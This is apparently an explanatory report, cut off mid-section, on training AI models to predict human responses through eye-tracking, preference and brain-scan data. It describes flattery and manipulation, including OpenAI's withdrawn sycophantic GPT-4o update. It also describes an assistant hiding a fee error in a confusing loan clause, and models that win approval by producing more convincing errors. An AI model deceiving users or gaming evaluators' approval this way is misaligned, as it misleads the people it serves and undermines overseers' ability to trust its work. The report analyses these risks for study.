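# Training AI models to predict human responses: gains for alignment and risks of manipulation

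## What it means to train a model on human responses

AI developers train models to predict how people respond, such as how long a reader will dwell on a word or which of two answers a user will prefer. A model, or part of a larger model, that does this is called a predictor. Developers train predictors because a system that anticipates people's reactions should better serve those who read, use and check what it produces.

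Suppose a model predicts which sentence in a document is most likely to confuse readers. An assistant drafting a loan agreement could use it to find a confusing clause on early repayment and split it into two plain ones. An assistant under pressure to get the agreement signed could instead leave the clause alone and hide an error about the fees in it, because a confused reader is unlikely to notice a wrong number. The predictor's output is the same in both cases, so testing its accuracy can't show whether the surrounding system will look for the wording predicted to confuse readers least or for the most confusing place to hide an error.

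### Records of people reacting

Human-response data are records of how people react to something. The most fine-grained are physical measurements, such as eye movements and brain scans. Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020), in *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, had 269 people read paragraphs from newspaper articles and answer a multiple-choice question on each, while a camera tracked their eyes a thousand times a second. Some readers saw the question before the paragraph and others only after it. The researchers divided the total time a reader looked at each word by that reader's total for the passage, so that slow and fast readers counted equally. People don't usually decide how long to look at a word, which makes such signals hard to fake but also hard to interpret.

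Choices and ratings are more deliberate. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) showed people two replies from an AI assistant and typically asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one. They also collected public judgments that people had made for other reasons, such as the popularity of answers on the question site Stack Exchange and Wikipedia edits that other editors had reversed as vandalism.

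Models can also be trained on the millions of human replies in chatbot logs, learning to continue a conversation from the human side. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) calls such a model a user language model and introduces some that pursue a stated goal in conversation as a user would. *MIMESIS* (2026) is a system trained to predict the user's next message. Chat logs seldom record why people wrote what they wrote, so its developers added a dataset in which users report their reasons for sending each message and their reactions to the answers.

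Human-response data records the response but not its cause, which the model has to infer. A long look at a word may mean that the word is difficult or that it matters for the question. A thumbs-up may mean that an answer was right or merely that it was pleasant to read.

### The predictor as an auxiliary loss

A predictor can enter training in three places. The mildest is as an auxiliary task, a second thing the model must predict because it may help with the main one. Training works by adjusting a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to shrink a measure of error called the loss. With an auxiliary task the loss has two parts:

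total loss = main loss + λ × human-prediction loss

The main loss measures the model's error on its main task, such as answering questions. The human-prediction loss measures how far its predictions about people fall from the recorded responses. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the human-prediction loss counts relative to the main loss. At zero the human data have no influence, and at a very high value the model learns to predict human responses at the expense of its main task. *Longer Fixations, More Computation* (2023) uses this form, with λ multiplying the error in predicting how long people's eyes rest on words. It computes the two losses on separate datasets, so the main task's texts don't need eye-tracking records.

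The human data can help only if the two jobs share machinery. Malmaud and colleagues took RoBERTa, an existing language model, and gave it two outputs that draw on the same internal representations, the numerical encodings into which it converts text. One output picks an answer. Its loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer: 0.22 if *p* is 0.8, and 1.39 if the model is guessing blindly among four options. The other output predicts what share of their reading time people will spend on each word of the passage. Its loss is

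L_gaze = −Σ RT(*w*) log RT_pred(*w*)

where RT(*w*) is the average share that readers gave to word *w*, RT_pred(*w*) is the model's prediction, and the sum runs over all the words. Words on which people lingered count for more, and the loss is lowest when predicted and actual shares agree. Since both errors feed back into the same representations, training favours encodings that serve both purposes. The bet is that whatever makes a human reader slow down is also worth the model's attention.

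Malmaud and colleagues write the total as (1 − α) × answer loss + α × gaze loss. Dividing by (1 − α) gives the form above with λ = α/(1 − α), so an α of 0.2 corresponds to a λ of 0.25 and an α of 0.8 to a λ of 4. They tried six values of α from 0 to 1 and kept the one that gave the most correct answers on held-out questions, so they would have chosen zero if the gaze data were useless. The model doesn't need eye tracking after training. The review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) describes several systems that learn from human signals in this way and afterwards need only text.

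An auxiliary loss rewards only accurate predictions, which matters for the risk of manipulation. The readers' responses are already recorded, so making anyone look longer or feel happier would not reduce the loss.

### The predictor as a reward

The incentive changes when a model is trained to maximise a predictor's output. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons between pieces of text and use them to train a reward model, which predicts human preference as a single score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The language model being adjusted is called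 the policy. Because the score is what Lambert calls "at best a proxy objective", developers also add constraints to keep the policy from over-optimising for it.

Askell and colleagues point out that a reward model can also serve as a filter, discarding the poorer of several drafts without changing the policy. Many tasks don't need a model that predicts human responses. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers now often reward the policy for passing the check. RLHF matters most for tone, advice and open-ended writing, where there may be no answer key and a person's opinion is the best measure available.

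The same records of human responses can be used for both an auxiliary loss and a reward. Suppose a predictor correctly forecasts that raters will dislike an answer. The auxiliary loss is low because the forecast was right, but if the forecast is used as a reward, the answer gets a low score, and training shifts the policy toward answers with higher predicted ratings, through whatever changes raise those ratings.

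### The predictor as a simulated person

A predictor can also play the user in conversations used to train a policy. Developers call such a predictor a user simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) built simulators both by instructing an ordinary language model to act like a user and by training one on real users' messages from a large collection of chatbot conversations. Their simulators receive a goal, such as having a text rewritten concisely. The assistant sees only the messages and must infer the goal from them, as it would with a real user. After at most five exchanges, two other language models that know the goal grade the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their grades is the reward.

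Here the predictor simulates how the user responds to the assistant, and something else does the grading. In reinforcement learning terms, Suh and colleagues treat the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that determines what happens after each action. Errors in that rule affect what the assistant learns. If the simulated user is never impatient or confused, the assistant gets no practice with people who are. The separation between simulation and grading is also easy to lose. If the judges scored how satisfied the simulated user seemed, the simulator would in effect be a reward model.

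### Flattery, persuasion and manipulation

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or candour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which it described in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable". A sycophantic answer need not change anyone's mind, and often it leaves a mistaken belief in place.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give the example of a fitness coach who wants a client to exercise more. A coach who explains the proven health benefits is persuading with reasons the client can inspect. Shaming the client about their body is manipulation, which changes beliefs or behaviour by deception or by exploiting a weakness. A coach may do both in the same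 session, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice.

Some definitions emphasize secrecy more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) refers to influence without the person's "full awareness or understanding", and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert. Secrecy is a useful warning sign but a poor test on its own, because manipulation can work on people who notice it. The shamed client, for example, knows exactly what the coach is doing and may still go running.

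The number of people who changed their minds also does not show whether they were manipulated or persuaded by honest argument. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separate harm in the process, which is undermining someone's ability to reason, from harm in the outcome. A manipulated client may end up healthier, and honest argument can end badly when a fact is missing. For example, someone may accept good reasons to serve a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy.

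OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 edition, since revised, the model could write a persuasive speech for a political candidate but should refuse to write a political letter playing on the insecurities of a neighbour named John (OpenAI, 2025). Writing that letter requires knowing John's weak points, which a model that predicted his responses well would reveal. The same model would also show where he stopped following an honest argument.

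### Two hypotheses about what the model learns

A model's overseer is the person or system that evaluates its work and whose verdict affects its training or use. In the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a city's public transport. The overseers are officials who review the plans, along with supporting metrics and arguments, and decide whether to build. Their approval is the only evidence they have that the design is good.

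According to the understanding hypothesis, a model that learns to predict people's responses also learns what they mean and value. For example, officials tend to approve of a transport plan because it would get people to work, so a model that predicts their approval across thousands of varied plans has to learn something about getting people to work. Developers want models to have this knowledge. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, argues that models need to understand human intentions and values in order to use good judgment where their instructions run out.

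On the acceptance hypothesis, the same training teaches a model what people will accept. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to evaluate it, such as giving approval with limited information and little time. Human-response data record the procedures. A system that optimizes hard for predicted approval can therefore fit the evaluator's quirks at the expense of the design's quality. This can happen without any intent to deceive, simply because a plan that looks good is easier to produce than one that is good. Because of this concern, Kumar and Garrabrant urge more work on AI systems that contain no models of humans.

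Both hypotheses can be true of one model, in proportions that vary by task. People can usually tell whether an answer addressed their question, so approval is decent evidence that it did. They have more trouble telling whether the answer was true. Even a model that understands people's values very well could misuse that understanding. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the 2026 Model Spec, which warns against optimising for "immediate approval" and also against treating the model's forecast of what a user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

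The awkward fact for anyone running such training is that a rise in approval fits either hypothesis. Let *q* be the share of a model's outputs that are correct, *h* the share of correct outputs that evaluators approve, and *f* the false-approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that they approve. Then

overall approval = *q* × *h* + (1 − *q*) × *f*

Some invented numbers show the trouble.

| | Correct outputs (*q*) | Approval of correct outputs (*h*) | False-approval rate (*f*) | Overall approval |
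|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 90% | 30% | 66% |
| After: better work | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% |
| After: more convincing errors | 60% | 90% | 60% | 78% |
| After: some of each | 70% | 90% | 50% | 78% |

Approval rises by twelve points in every row. In the second row, the model makes half as many mistakes as before. In the third, it makes as many mistakes as before, but evaluators approve twice as many of them. To tell the rows apart, someone must know which outputs were wrong without relying on the evaluators. That is easy for a spelling test, but for a city's transport plan it may not be possible until the trains are running.

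## Training on reading times and eye movements

Reading times are an appealing signal to start with because they don't record approval or disapproval. A model trained to predict how long readers spend on each word isn't directly taught what pleases people. Reading times are therefore a good way to test whether training on human responses can improve a model without teaching it to seek approval. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether this training improves the model at all.

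### Surprisal

Most of this work starts from the observation that people read predictable words faster. Researchers measure predictability with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ P(*w* | preceding words)

Suppose a sentence begins "She spread the toast with", and the next word is "butter" with probability 1/2, "jam" with probability 1/8 and "paint" with probability 1/1024. The surprisals are 1, 3 and 10 bits, since each halving of the probability adds one bit. According to surprisal theory, the effort of processing a word rises in proportion to its surprisal, so each bit should add the same amount of reading time. If readers needed 180 milliseconds plus 5 for each bit (invented numbers), they would spend 185 milliseconds on "butter", 195 on "jam" and 230 on "paint", ignoring differences in the words' length and familiarity.

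The usual explanation is that readers predict upcoming words, so a word they partly expected takes less effort to process. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, note that the brain also responds less strongly to predictable words.

The theory assumes that readers have something like a probability for each possible next word, which nobody can observe. Researchers traditionally estimated it by asking people to fill in the blank and counting the answers. This works for likely words such as "butter" but not for rare ones, because telling apart two continuations that almost nobody produces would take many millions of participants. A language model gives a probability for every word without those participants, so researchers began to use models' surprisals in place of people's.

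### Fitting GPT-2 to human readers

Most researchers measured how well an existing language model's surprisals matched human reading times. Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, instead adjusted the model until the match improved. They used the small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 (117, 345 and 762 million parameters). GPT-2 dates from 2019, so their results are about a much older kind of model than developers use now.

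The method begins with an ordinary linear regression, which predicts how long readers look at a word before moving on for the first time:

predicted time = β₁ × surprisal + β₂ × rarity + β₃ × length + constant

Rarity is the word's surprisal when the context is ignored, and length is its number of letters. The language model enters only through the first term. Kiegeland and colleagues then define a reward for the language model, whose parameters they write as θ:

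reward(θ) = −min over β of the average of (actual time − predicted time)²

In words, they find the coefficients that fit the reading times best, measure the squared error that remains, and put a minus sign in front. A standard formula gives the best coefficients directly:

β* = (XᵀX + ρI)⁻¹ Xᵀψ

Here X is a table with one row of predictors per word, ψ is the list of actual reading times, I is the identity matrix, and ρ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. Because the formula is differentiable, the training procedure can compute how a small change in any of GPT-2's parameters would alter the surprisals, and through them the best-fitting line and the error. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

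Despite its name, this reward works like the auxiliary loss in the previous section, because GPT-2 can improve its score only by assigning probabilities that track where readers slowed down.

Nothing in the reward stops GPT-2 from wrecking its knowledge of English along the way. Kiegeland and colleagues therefore ran some of the training with a penalty:

objective = reward − λ × KL(original model ‖ adjusted model)

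The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the adjusted model's next-word probabilities have drifted from the original's. In this formula, λ sets how strongly this drift is penalized, whereas earlier it set the weight of the human data. They tried values of 0, 5, 50 and 500. These values are large because the squared errors, computed from times in milliseconds, run into the thousands.

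The reading times came from three collections of English eye-tracking data. In the Dundee corpus, 10 people read newspaper articles, in Provo 84 people read 55 short paragraphs, and in ZuCo two groups of 12 and 18 people read Wikipedia sentences and film reviews. Kiegeland and colleagues trained on each collection and tested on held-out text from all three, giving nine pairings of training and test data for each size of GPT-2. Their main score is how much adding surprisal to a regression on word length and rarity improves its predictions of held-out reading times.

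Training raised that score on most pairings. Without the penalty, the largest gain for gaze duration was 81%, for GPT-2 large trained and tested on ZuCo. Gains were smaller when the test texts came from a different collection, down to 2% for two of the models trained on ZuCo and tested on Provo. These figures compare the starting point with the best point during training, which slightly overstates the gains. To measure this effect, the researchers ran a check, reported in the appendix, that replaced the real reading times with random numbers of the same average and spread. Prediction tended to get worse during training, as expected, but the best point still beat the starting point by up to 9% in some runs. The 2% gains may therefore be noise, but the 81% gain is too large to explain that way.

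Fitting the models to readers made them worse at language modeling. Perplexity, which is two raised to the average surprisal, generally rose as the fit improved. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Accuracy fell slightly on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The adjusted models also repeated themselves more. After training on Provo, the share of distinct words in GPT-2 large's short continuations dropped from 85% to 69%.

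With the KL penalty at its strongest setting, the gain on ZuCo shrank from 81% to 35%. Perplexity rose less, but grammar scores still tended to fall.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the human data. The Provo training set held about 56 sentences, and thousands of training steps on so little text might harm a model whatever the target. The random-number check could have shown whether it did, but Kiegeland and colleagues report only its effect on reading-time prediction, not those models' grammar scores or perplexity. A permuted control, which keeps the real responses but attaches them to the wrong words, would be an even more precise test.

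### Models that predict better than people do

There is good reason to expect at least the perplexity to rise. Until about 2022, language models that predicted the next word better also matched human reading times better. Then the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen argue that newer models predict the next word too well to resemble a human reader.

Their example is the sentence "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". A large language model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers never knew the fact or have forgotten it, so they slow down. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of twelve, while Llama 3, a family of open models released by Meta in 2024, was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Language models also keep an almost perfect record of the text so far, so a minor character's name that returns after fifty pages is much easier for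 them than for us. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) finds that larger models underestimate how long people spend on names and overestimate how long they spend on function words such as "the" and "of".

To match a reader's surprise at "Tupelo", a model has to give the right answer a lower probability, which raises its perplexity. So wherever the model already predicts better than people do, any training that makes its probabilities more human will also make its predictions worse. This doesn't explain the fall in grammar scores as well, since people are rather good at grammar.

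A model could, however, contain information about Tupelo and also predict that most readers don't know it. This takes two outputs, one for the next word and one for the reader's response. Malmaud and colleagues arranged their question-answering system this way. Improving one prediction worsens the other only when the same probabilities have to serve both purposes.

Newer and larger models can learn to produce such predictions separately, though not reliably. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write an estimated reading time for each word of a sentence. With no training examples, the estimates explained about 27% of the variation in eye-tracking data. The researchers then fine-tuned three models on 303 sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini improved and beat a regression on length, frequency and surprisal. Two open models, Gemma 3 with 27 billion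 parameters and Qwen3 with 32 billion, did worse than before fine-tuning. The three fine-tuned models explained between 8% and 57% of the variation. Clark and colleagues didn't test how the training affected the models' other abilities, so their study doesn't show whether the trade-off found in GPT-2 also occurs in these larger models.

### Predicted gaze in a reward model

In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) report much better results from GazeReward, a system they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. They used eye movements to help a reward model choose between two answers, rather than to change how a model predicts words.

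A separate, frozen model predicts how long a person would look at each word of a prompt and answer, so nobody's eye movements are recorded for these answers. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues tried two such gaze predictors, both trained on eye-tracking collections like ZuCo. One outputs total reading time, and the other outputs up to five measures, including the number of fixations (pauses of the eyes) and the length of the first fixation. A small neural network converts these numbers into the same format as the reward model's encoding of the text. The system then either places them in front of the text or adds them to it word by word. The reward model is trained in the standard way, with a loss based on the Bradley–Terry formula that pushes the score of the answer people preferred above the score of the other.

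The researchers built reward models from three open language models and trained them on two sets of human preferences: OASST1, which contains conversations written and ranked by volunteers, and HelpSteer2, which contains answers rated for helpfulness. They also tested the models trained on OASST1 with RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, reasoning and safety. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model picked the better answer (guessing would score 50), first without gaze and then with the best gaze variant.

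| Starting model | OASST1 | HelpSteer2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 → 70.2 | 54.7 → 62.3 | 46.9 → 58.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 → 71.5 | 53.3 → 62.4 | 50.9 → 58.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 → 71.0 | 54.1 → 58.7 | 41.2 → 60.5 |

These are gains of 4 to 19 points. The paper usually states them as percentages of the baseline, which makes them look bigger. It reports the 7.6-point gain for Llama 3 8B Instruct on HelpSteer2 as 13.9%, and the 19-point gain for Mistral on RewardBench as nearly 47%.

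The test sets are small, with 416 pairs for OASST1 and 364 for HelpSteer2. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved by about 18 correct pairs on OASST1 and 28 on HelpSteer2. Sampling error alone is about 2.3 percentage points for a single accuracy score on OASST1 and 2.6 on HelpSteer2. The paper's margins are narrower because they reflect only the variation between three training runs on the same test pairs. However, every gaze variant beat its baseline on both test sets, which luck in choosing the best variant would not explain.

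A baseline of 54.7% on HelpSteer2 is hard to distinguish from guessing. On RewardBench, two of the three baselines score below 50%, so they choose the worse answer more often than the better one. Reversing all of the Mistral baseline's choices would give 58.8%, nearly as good as the 60.5% with gaze. Adding gaze to such weak baselines may have fixed a problem that ordinary training on more data would also have fixed.

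It is unclear where the improvement could come from. The gaze predictor receives the same text as the reward model, so its output can't contain any information about the answer that isn't in the text. But the predictor was trained on data from real readers, so its output could direct the reward model to the words that matter to people. The output could also just summarize word length and rarity, or the small added network might improve training regardless of what numbers pass through it.

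Feeding the reward model random gaze data, or gaze data shuffled between words, would help to separate these explanations, but Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report no such control in the main text or the appendix. They also did not train a policy on the improved reward model, which they leave to future work, so they have not yet shown that GazeReward improves an assistant's answers.

In *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran GazeReward on OASST1 with the two Llama 3 models. Its average accuracy across six runs per setting was between 68.4% and 70.3%, close to the original. But accuracy was less steady than in the original, and in two of the four settings the standard deviation between runs was about 4 or 5 points, as large as the original gain.

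Lee and colleagues then spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, mostly to the right, because readers of English take in more text to the right of where they are looking. That raised the averages to between 71.2% and 74.8%. They compared the new version with GazeReward, not with a text-only reward model, and used only models with 8 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether gaze would help a much stronger reward model.

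### People reading model answers

GazeReward's predictors learned from people reading news, novels and film reviews. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) studied how people read a chatbot's answers. They tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of answers from OASST1 and chose between them.

Readers spent slightly more time per word on the answers that the original volunteers had rejected, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. This fits the idea that bad answers take more effort to read. But the preferred answers were also consistently longer, and people may skim long answers, which would lower their time per word regardless of quality.

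The same study ran one of GazeReward's two types of gaze predictor on these answers. The predicted gaze differed less between preferred and rejected answers than the real gaze did. On the answers where all three readers agreed, the real differences remained, but none of the predicted ones reached statistical significance. So people's gaze weakly reflects their preferences, and the predicted gaze loses part of that signal. This makes it less likely that GazeReward's gains come from imitating readers' reactions to good and bad answers.

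Real recordings avoid the puzzle about information, because an actual reader's behaviour can reveal things that the text doesn't. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams to track the gaze of 59 online workers as they questioned chatbots, and also recorded their mouse movements. On 695 side-by-side comparisons, reward models given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time. Adding the recordings raised this to 64%. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, partly because people have to scroll to read a long answer. The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features on the full dataset, including the comparisons they later used for testing.

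Unlike the GazeReward team, Chang and colleagues also trained policies, using the predicted preferences to adjust eight language models. Language models and human annotators judged the answers, and the improvement in quality rose from 0.12 with the text-only reward model to 0.35 with the recordings.

This is the best evidence so far that reading behaviour can improve what an assistant writes, but it also shows a risk in training on that behaviour. The workers chose among topics they had heard of but didn't know well, and the answers seldom contained errors that such a reader would notice. Their scrolling and lingering can show that an answer held their interest, but they reveal little about whether it was true.

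### Steering how easily people read

A gaze predictor can also shape text directly as a language model writes it. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, trained a small version of GPT-2 on the eye movements of 107 native English speakers to predict first-pass reading time. They paired it with a version of Llama 3.2 that has 3 billion parameters. At each step, Llama proposes its eight most likely continuations, and the system ranks them by

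total score = log probability + gaze weight × predicted reading time

Suppose Llama gives "substantial" a log probability of −0.9 and "large" −1.2, and their predicted reading times are 0.4 and −0.3, on a scale where zero is average. (All four numbers are invented.) With a gaze weight of 0, the system picks "substantial". With a weight of −2, the scores become −1.7 and −0.6, so it picks "large". With a weight of +2, the scores become −0.1 and −1.8, and the gap in favor of "substantial" grows from 0.3 to 1.7.

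Säuberli and colleagues generated short stories at weights of −2, 0 and +2 and tracked the eye movements of 12 native and 12 non-native speakers as they read them. As the weight rose, both groups read more slowly and rated the stories as more difficult. The effect was stronger for non-native speakers. Ratings of how interesting the stories were hardly changed. Beyond weights of about 3 in either direction, the text sometimes degenerated into repetition.

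The method works mostly by swapping words. Once the researchers accounted for word length and how many people know each word, the gaze weight explained nothing further about native speakers' reading times. For non-native speakers, only the slowdown at a weight of +2 exceeded what those two features predicted. It was also simpler to make a text harder to read than easier, because every sentence takes some minimum effort to read but there is no maximum.

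This is a working version of the loan agreement example from the start of the report. The sign of one number determines whether the assistant makes text easier or harder to read, and changing the sign requires no retraining. The experiment didn't test whether people overlook mistakes in the harder versions. Readers answered 94% of the comprehension questions correctly overall, so at these settings the added difficulty didn't stop them from following a story.

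### Why the results conflict

The results disagree partly because the experiments measure success differently. Perplexity and BLiMP test a model's grasp of text, which GPT-2 had already learned from far more material than any eye-tracking study could supply. A reward model has to predict people's preferences, so data about people is more likely to help it. The methods also use the human data differently. Kiegeland and colleagues trained GPT-2's own word probabilities to reflect it, which displaced some of what the model had learned before, whereas GazeReward adds it as an extra input that the reward model doesn't have to use.

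A reward model that starts out barely better than guessing has a lot of room to improve, and almost any sensible hint might help it. Much of the information in reading times is fairly basic. Word length and frequency alone explained 31.4% of the variation in reading times, while the gaze predictor built by Säuberli and colleagues explained 35.5%. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, searched language models for information that predicts reading times in five languages. They found it concentrated in the early layers, which they associate with simple features of words and sentence structure. If larger models already represent these features, eye tracking may teach them little more about language.

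That explanation is plausible but untested, and testing it would take few resources. Someone could retrain GazeReward with word length and frequency in place of predicted gaze, passed through the same small network. If accuracy rose just as much, the predicted gaze would have contributed nothing beyond what word length and frequency provide.

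## Training on brain recordings and similarity judgments

A reading time is one number per word, whereas a brain scan contains tens of thousands of numbers, so it could hold much more information about how people understand language. Researchers who train on scans have also run the permuted controls missing from the eye-tracking work. Their results bear on three separate claims: that human data makes a model better at its tasks, more robust to unusual or hostile inputs, and safer in its behavior.

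### How brain-tuning works

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and typically records a value for each one every two seconds. The signal peaks about six seconds after whatever caused it, so each scan blurs the responses to many words.

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-Tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) fine-tuned three speech models using brain scans of eight people listening to stories. Each person heard 27 stories from the podcast The Moth Radio Hour, which lasted 6.4 hours in total. The models were Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and the part of OpenAI's Whisper that encodes audio, each with about 90 million parameters.

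The model processes 16 seconds of audio at a time and produces a long series of vectors, each a list of 768 numbers. In Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, each vector covers 20 milliseconds. A pooling layer averages the vectors into one. A projection head, which is a single linear layer, then converts that average into a predicted value for every voxel, with an allowance for the delay in the signal. The loss is the squared error:

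L_brain = average over voxels of (recorded value − predicted value)²

Training adjusts the projection head and most of the speech model to reduce this error. Moussa and colleagues dropped the noisiest voxels, leaving 30,000 to 50,000 per person, and trained a separate model for each person.

Brain-tuning raised the brain alignment of Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT by about 30% in the regions that process meaning, but Whisper showed no significant gain. Brain alignment is the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity on new material, adjusted for noise in the scans.

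The researchers also tested the models on six speech tasks: transcribing speech, recognising single words, identifying speech sounds, matching a request to an action, recognising emotions, and classifying sentences by the purpose linguists designed them for (for example, to bring out a speaker's dialect). Brain-tuning improved performance on every task except emotion recognition, where one model got slightly better and two got slightly worse.

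The largest gains were in identifying speech sounds and classifying sentences. Moussa and colleagues count these as evidence of better semantic understanding, because training on the representations of a text model helped with the same two tasks. This argument is rather indirect, since neither task tests whether a model understands what a sentence means. Brain-tuning also helped on a more direct test, which involved matching requests such as "Wake me up at eight o'clock" to actions such as setting an alarm.

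The study's controls show that the gains depended on pairing the scans with the correct speech. Further training on the same audio without scans left performance roughly unchanged, and training on scans matched to the wrong audio generally made the models worse than the originals. But the gains did not require brain data. When the researchers trained Wav2vec 2.0 to predict the representations of Llama 2, a text model, it did slightly better than the brain-tuned version on the two tasks with the largest gains.

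In a follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) trained Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on brain scans from three people at once, with about 16 hours of audio per person. They mapped all the scans onto a common brain surface so that one projection head could serve all three people. For people whose scans weren't used in the tuning, the tuned models needed about a fifth of the usual data to match the original models' best brain alignment. With all the data, alignment was up to 50% higher.

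These numbers measure how well the models predict brains. The only other abilities Moussa and Toneva tested were identifying speech sounds and classifying sentences. Performance rose with the amount of scan data until it matched that of a model trained on Llama 2's representations. They did not include permuted scans in their comparisons.

*Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) also measures success by how well models predict brain activity. ECoG records this activity through electrodes placed directly on the brain, so the improvement suggests that fMRI-tuned models learn more than the quirks of a scanner, but it doesn't show that they handle language better.

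Brain-tuning may also do little for today's much larger models. In the 2024 experiments, larger speech models gained less from the same amount of scan data.

### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, reasoned that if a model's language ability depends on what it shares with the brain, removing what is shared should impair that ability. They tested three text models: BERT, GPT-2 and the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The brain scans came from eight people who had read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel, one word every half second, and six who had read 11 Moth stories.

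Each model had one output for predicting words and another for predicting scans, with

total loss = 0.1 × language loss + 10 × brain loss

This corresponds to a λ of 100 in the earlier notation for auxiliary tasks, though the two losses are on different scales. Merlin and Toneva trained three versions of each model.

The misaligned version learned to predict brain activity badly. Its brain loss was −*r*², where *r* is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. The projection head was trained to reduce this loss as usual, but a gradient reversal layer flipped the sign of the gradient before it reached the rest of the model. The head therefore learned to extract information about the scans while the rest of the model learned to remove it. Squaring *r* means the model has to bring the correlation to zero rather than make it negative. Predictions with a correlation of −0.5 are as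 informative as ones with a correlation of 0.5, because flipping their sign makes the correlation positive.

The permuted control, which Merlin and Toneva call "brain preserving", went through the same procedure, including the gradient reversal, but with the scans in shuffled order. Shuffled scans have no real connection to the text, so the model had little to unlearn and kept most of its brain alignment. The brain-tuned version used correctly matched scans without the reversal, and its loss was −*r*.

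Merlin and Toneva then tested all the models on more than 200 datasets from Holmes, a benchmark of linguistic knowledge. For each dataset, a small classifier called a probe predicts a fact from the model's internal representations, such as whether a word is a noun or whether "the cucumber were hurled" is grammatical. One version wins on a dataset if its advantage is statistically significant over six runs of the probe. The table compares the versions across all datasets. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions were equally good.

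| Model and text | Permuted beats misaligned | Brain-tuned beats permuted | Brain-tuned beats original |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Harry Potter | *p* < 0.001 | *p* < 0.001 | not significant |
| BERT, Moth | *p* < 0.01 | *p* < 0.001 | *p* < 0.05 |
| GPT-2, Harry Potter | *p* = 0.055 | *p* < 0.001 | not significant |
| GPT-2, Moth | no consistent difference | *p* < 0.001 | *p* < 0.001 |
| Llama 3.2, Harry Potter | *p* < 0.001 | *p* < 0.001 | *p* < 0.001 |
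| Llama 3.2, Moth | *p* < 0.001 | *p* < 0.001 | *p* < 0.01 |

Brain misalignment clearly hurt the language performance of BERT and Llama. The losses were most consistent in syntax, which was significantly worse in all four experiments on these models, followed by semantics, which was worse in three. The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. On the Moth stories, the procedure significantly reduced brain alignment for only three of the six participants, so there was less reason to expect a loss in language performance. That doesn't explain the Harry Potter result, which narrowly missed significance even though alignment fell for seven of the eight participants.

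Win rates don't show how large the losses were, so a small but consistent disadvantage counts as much as a large one. The probes also test what information a model's representations contain, which is not quite the same as how well the model writes or answers questions.

### What the permuted control can and cannot rule out

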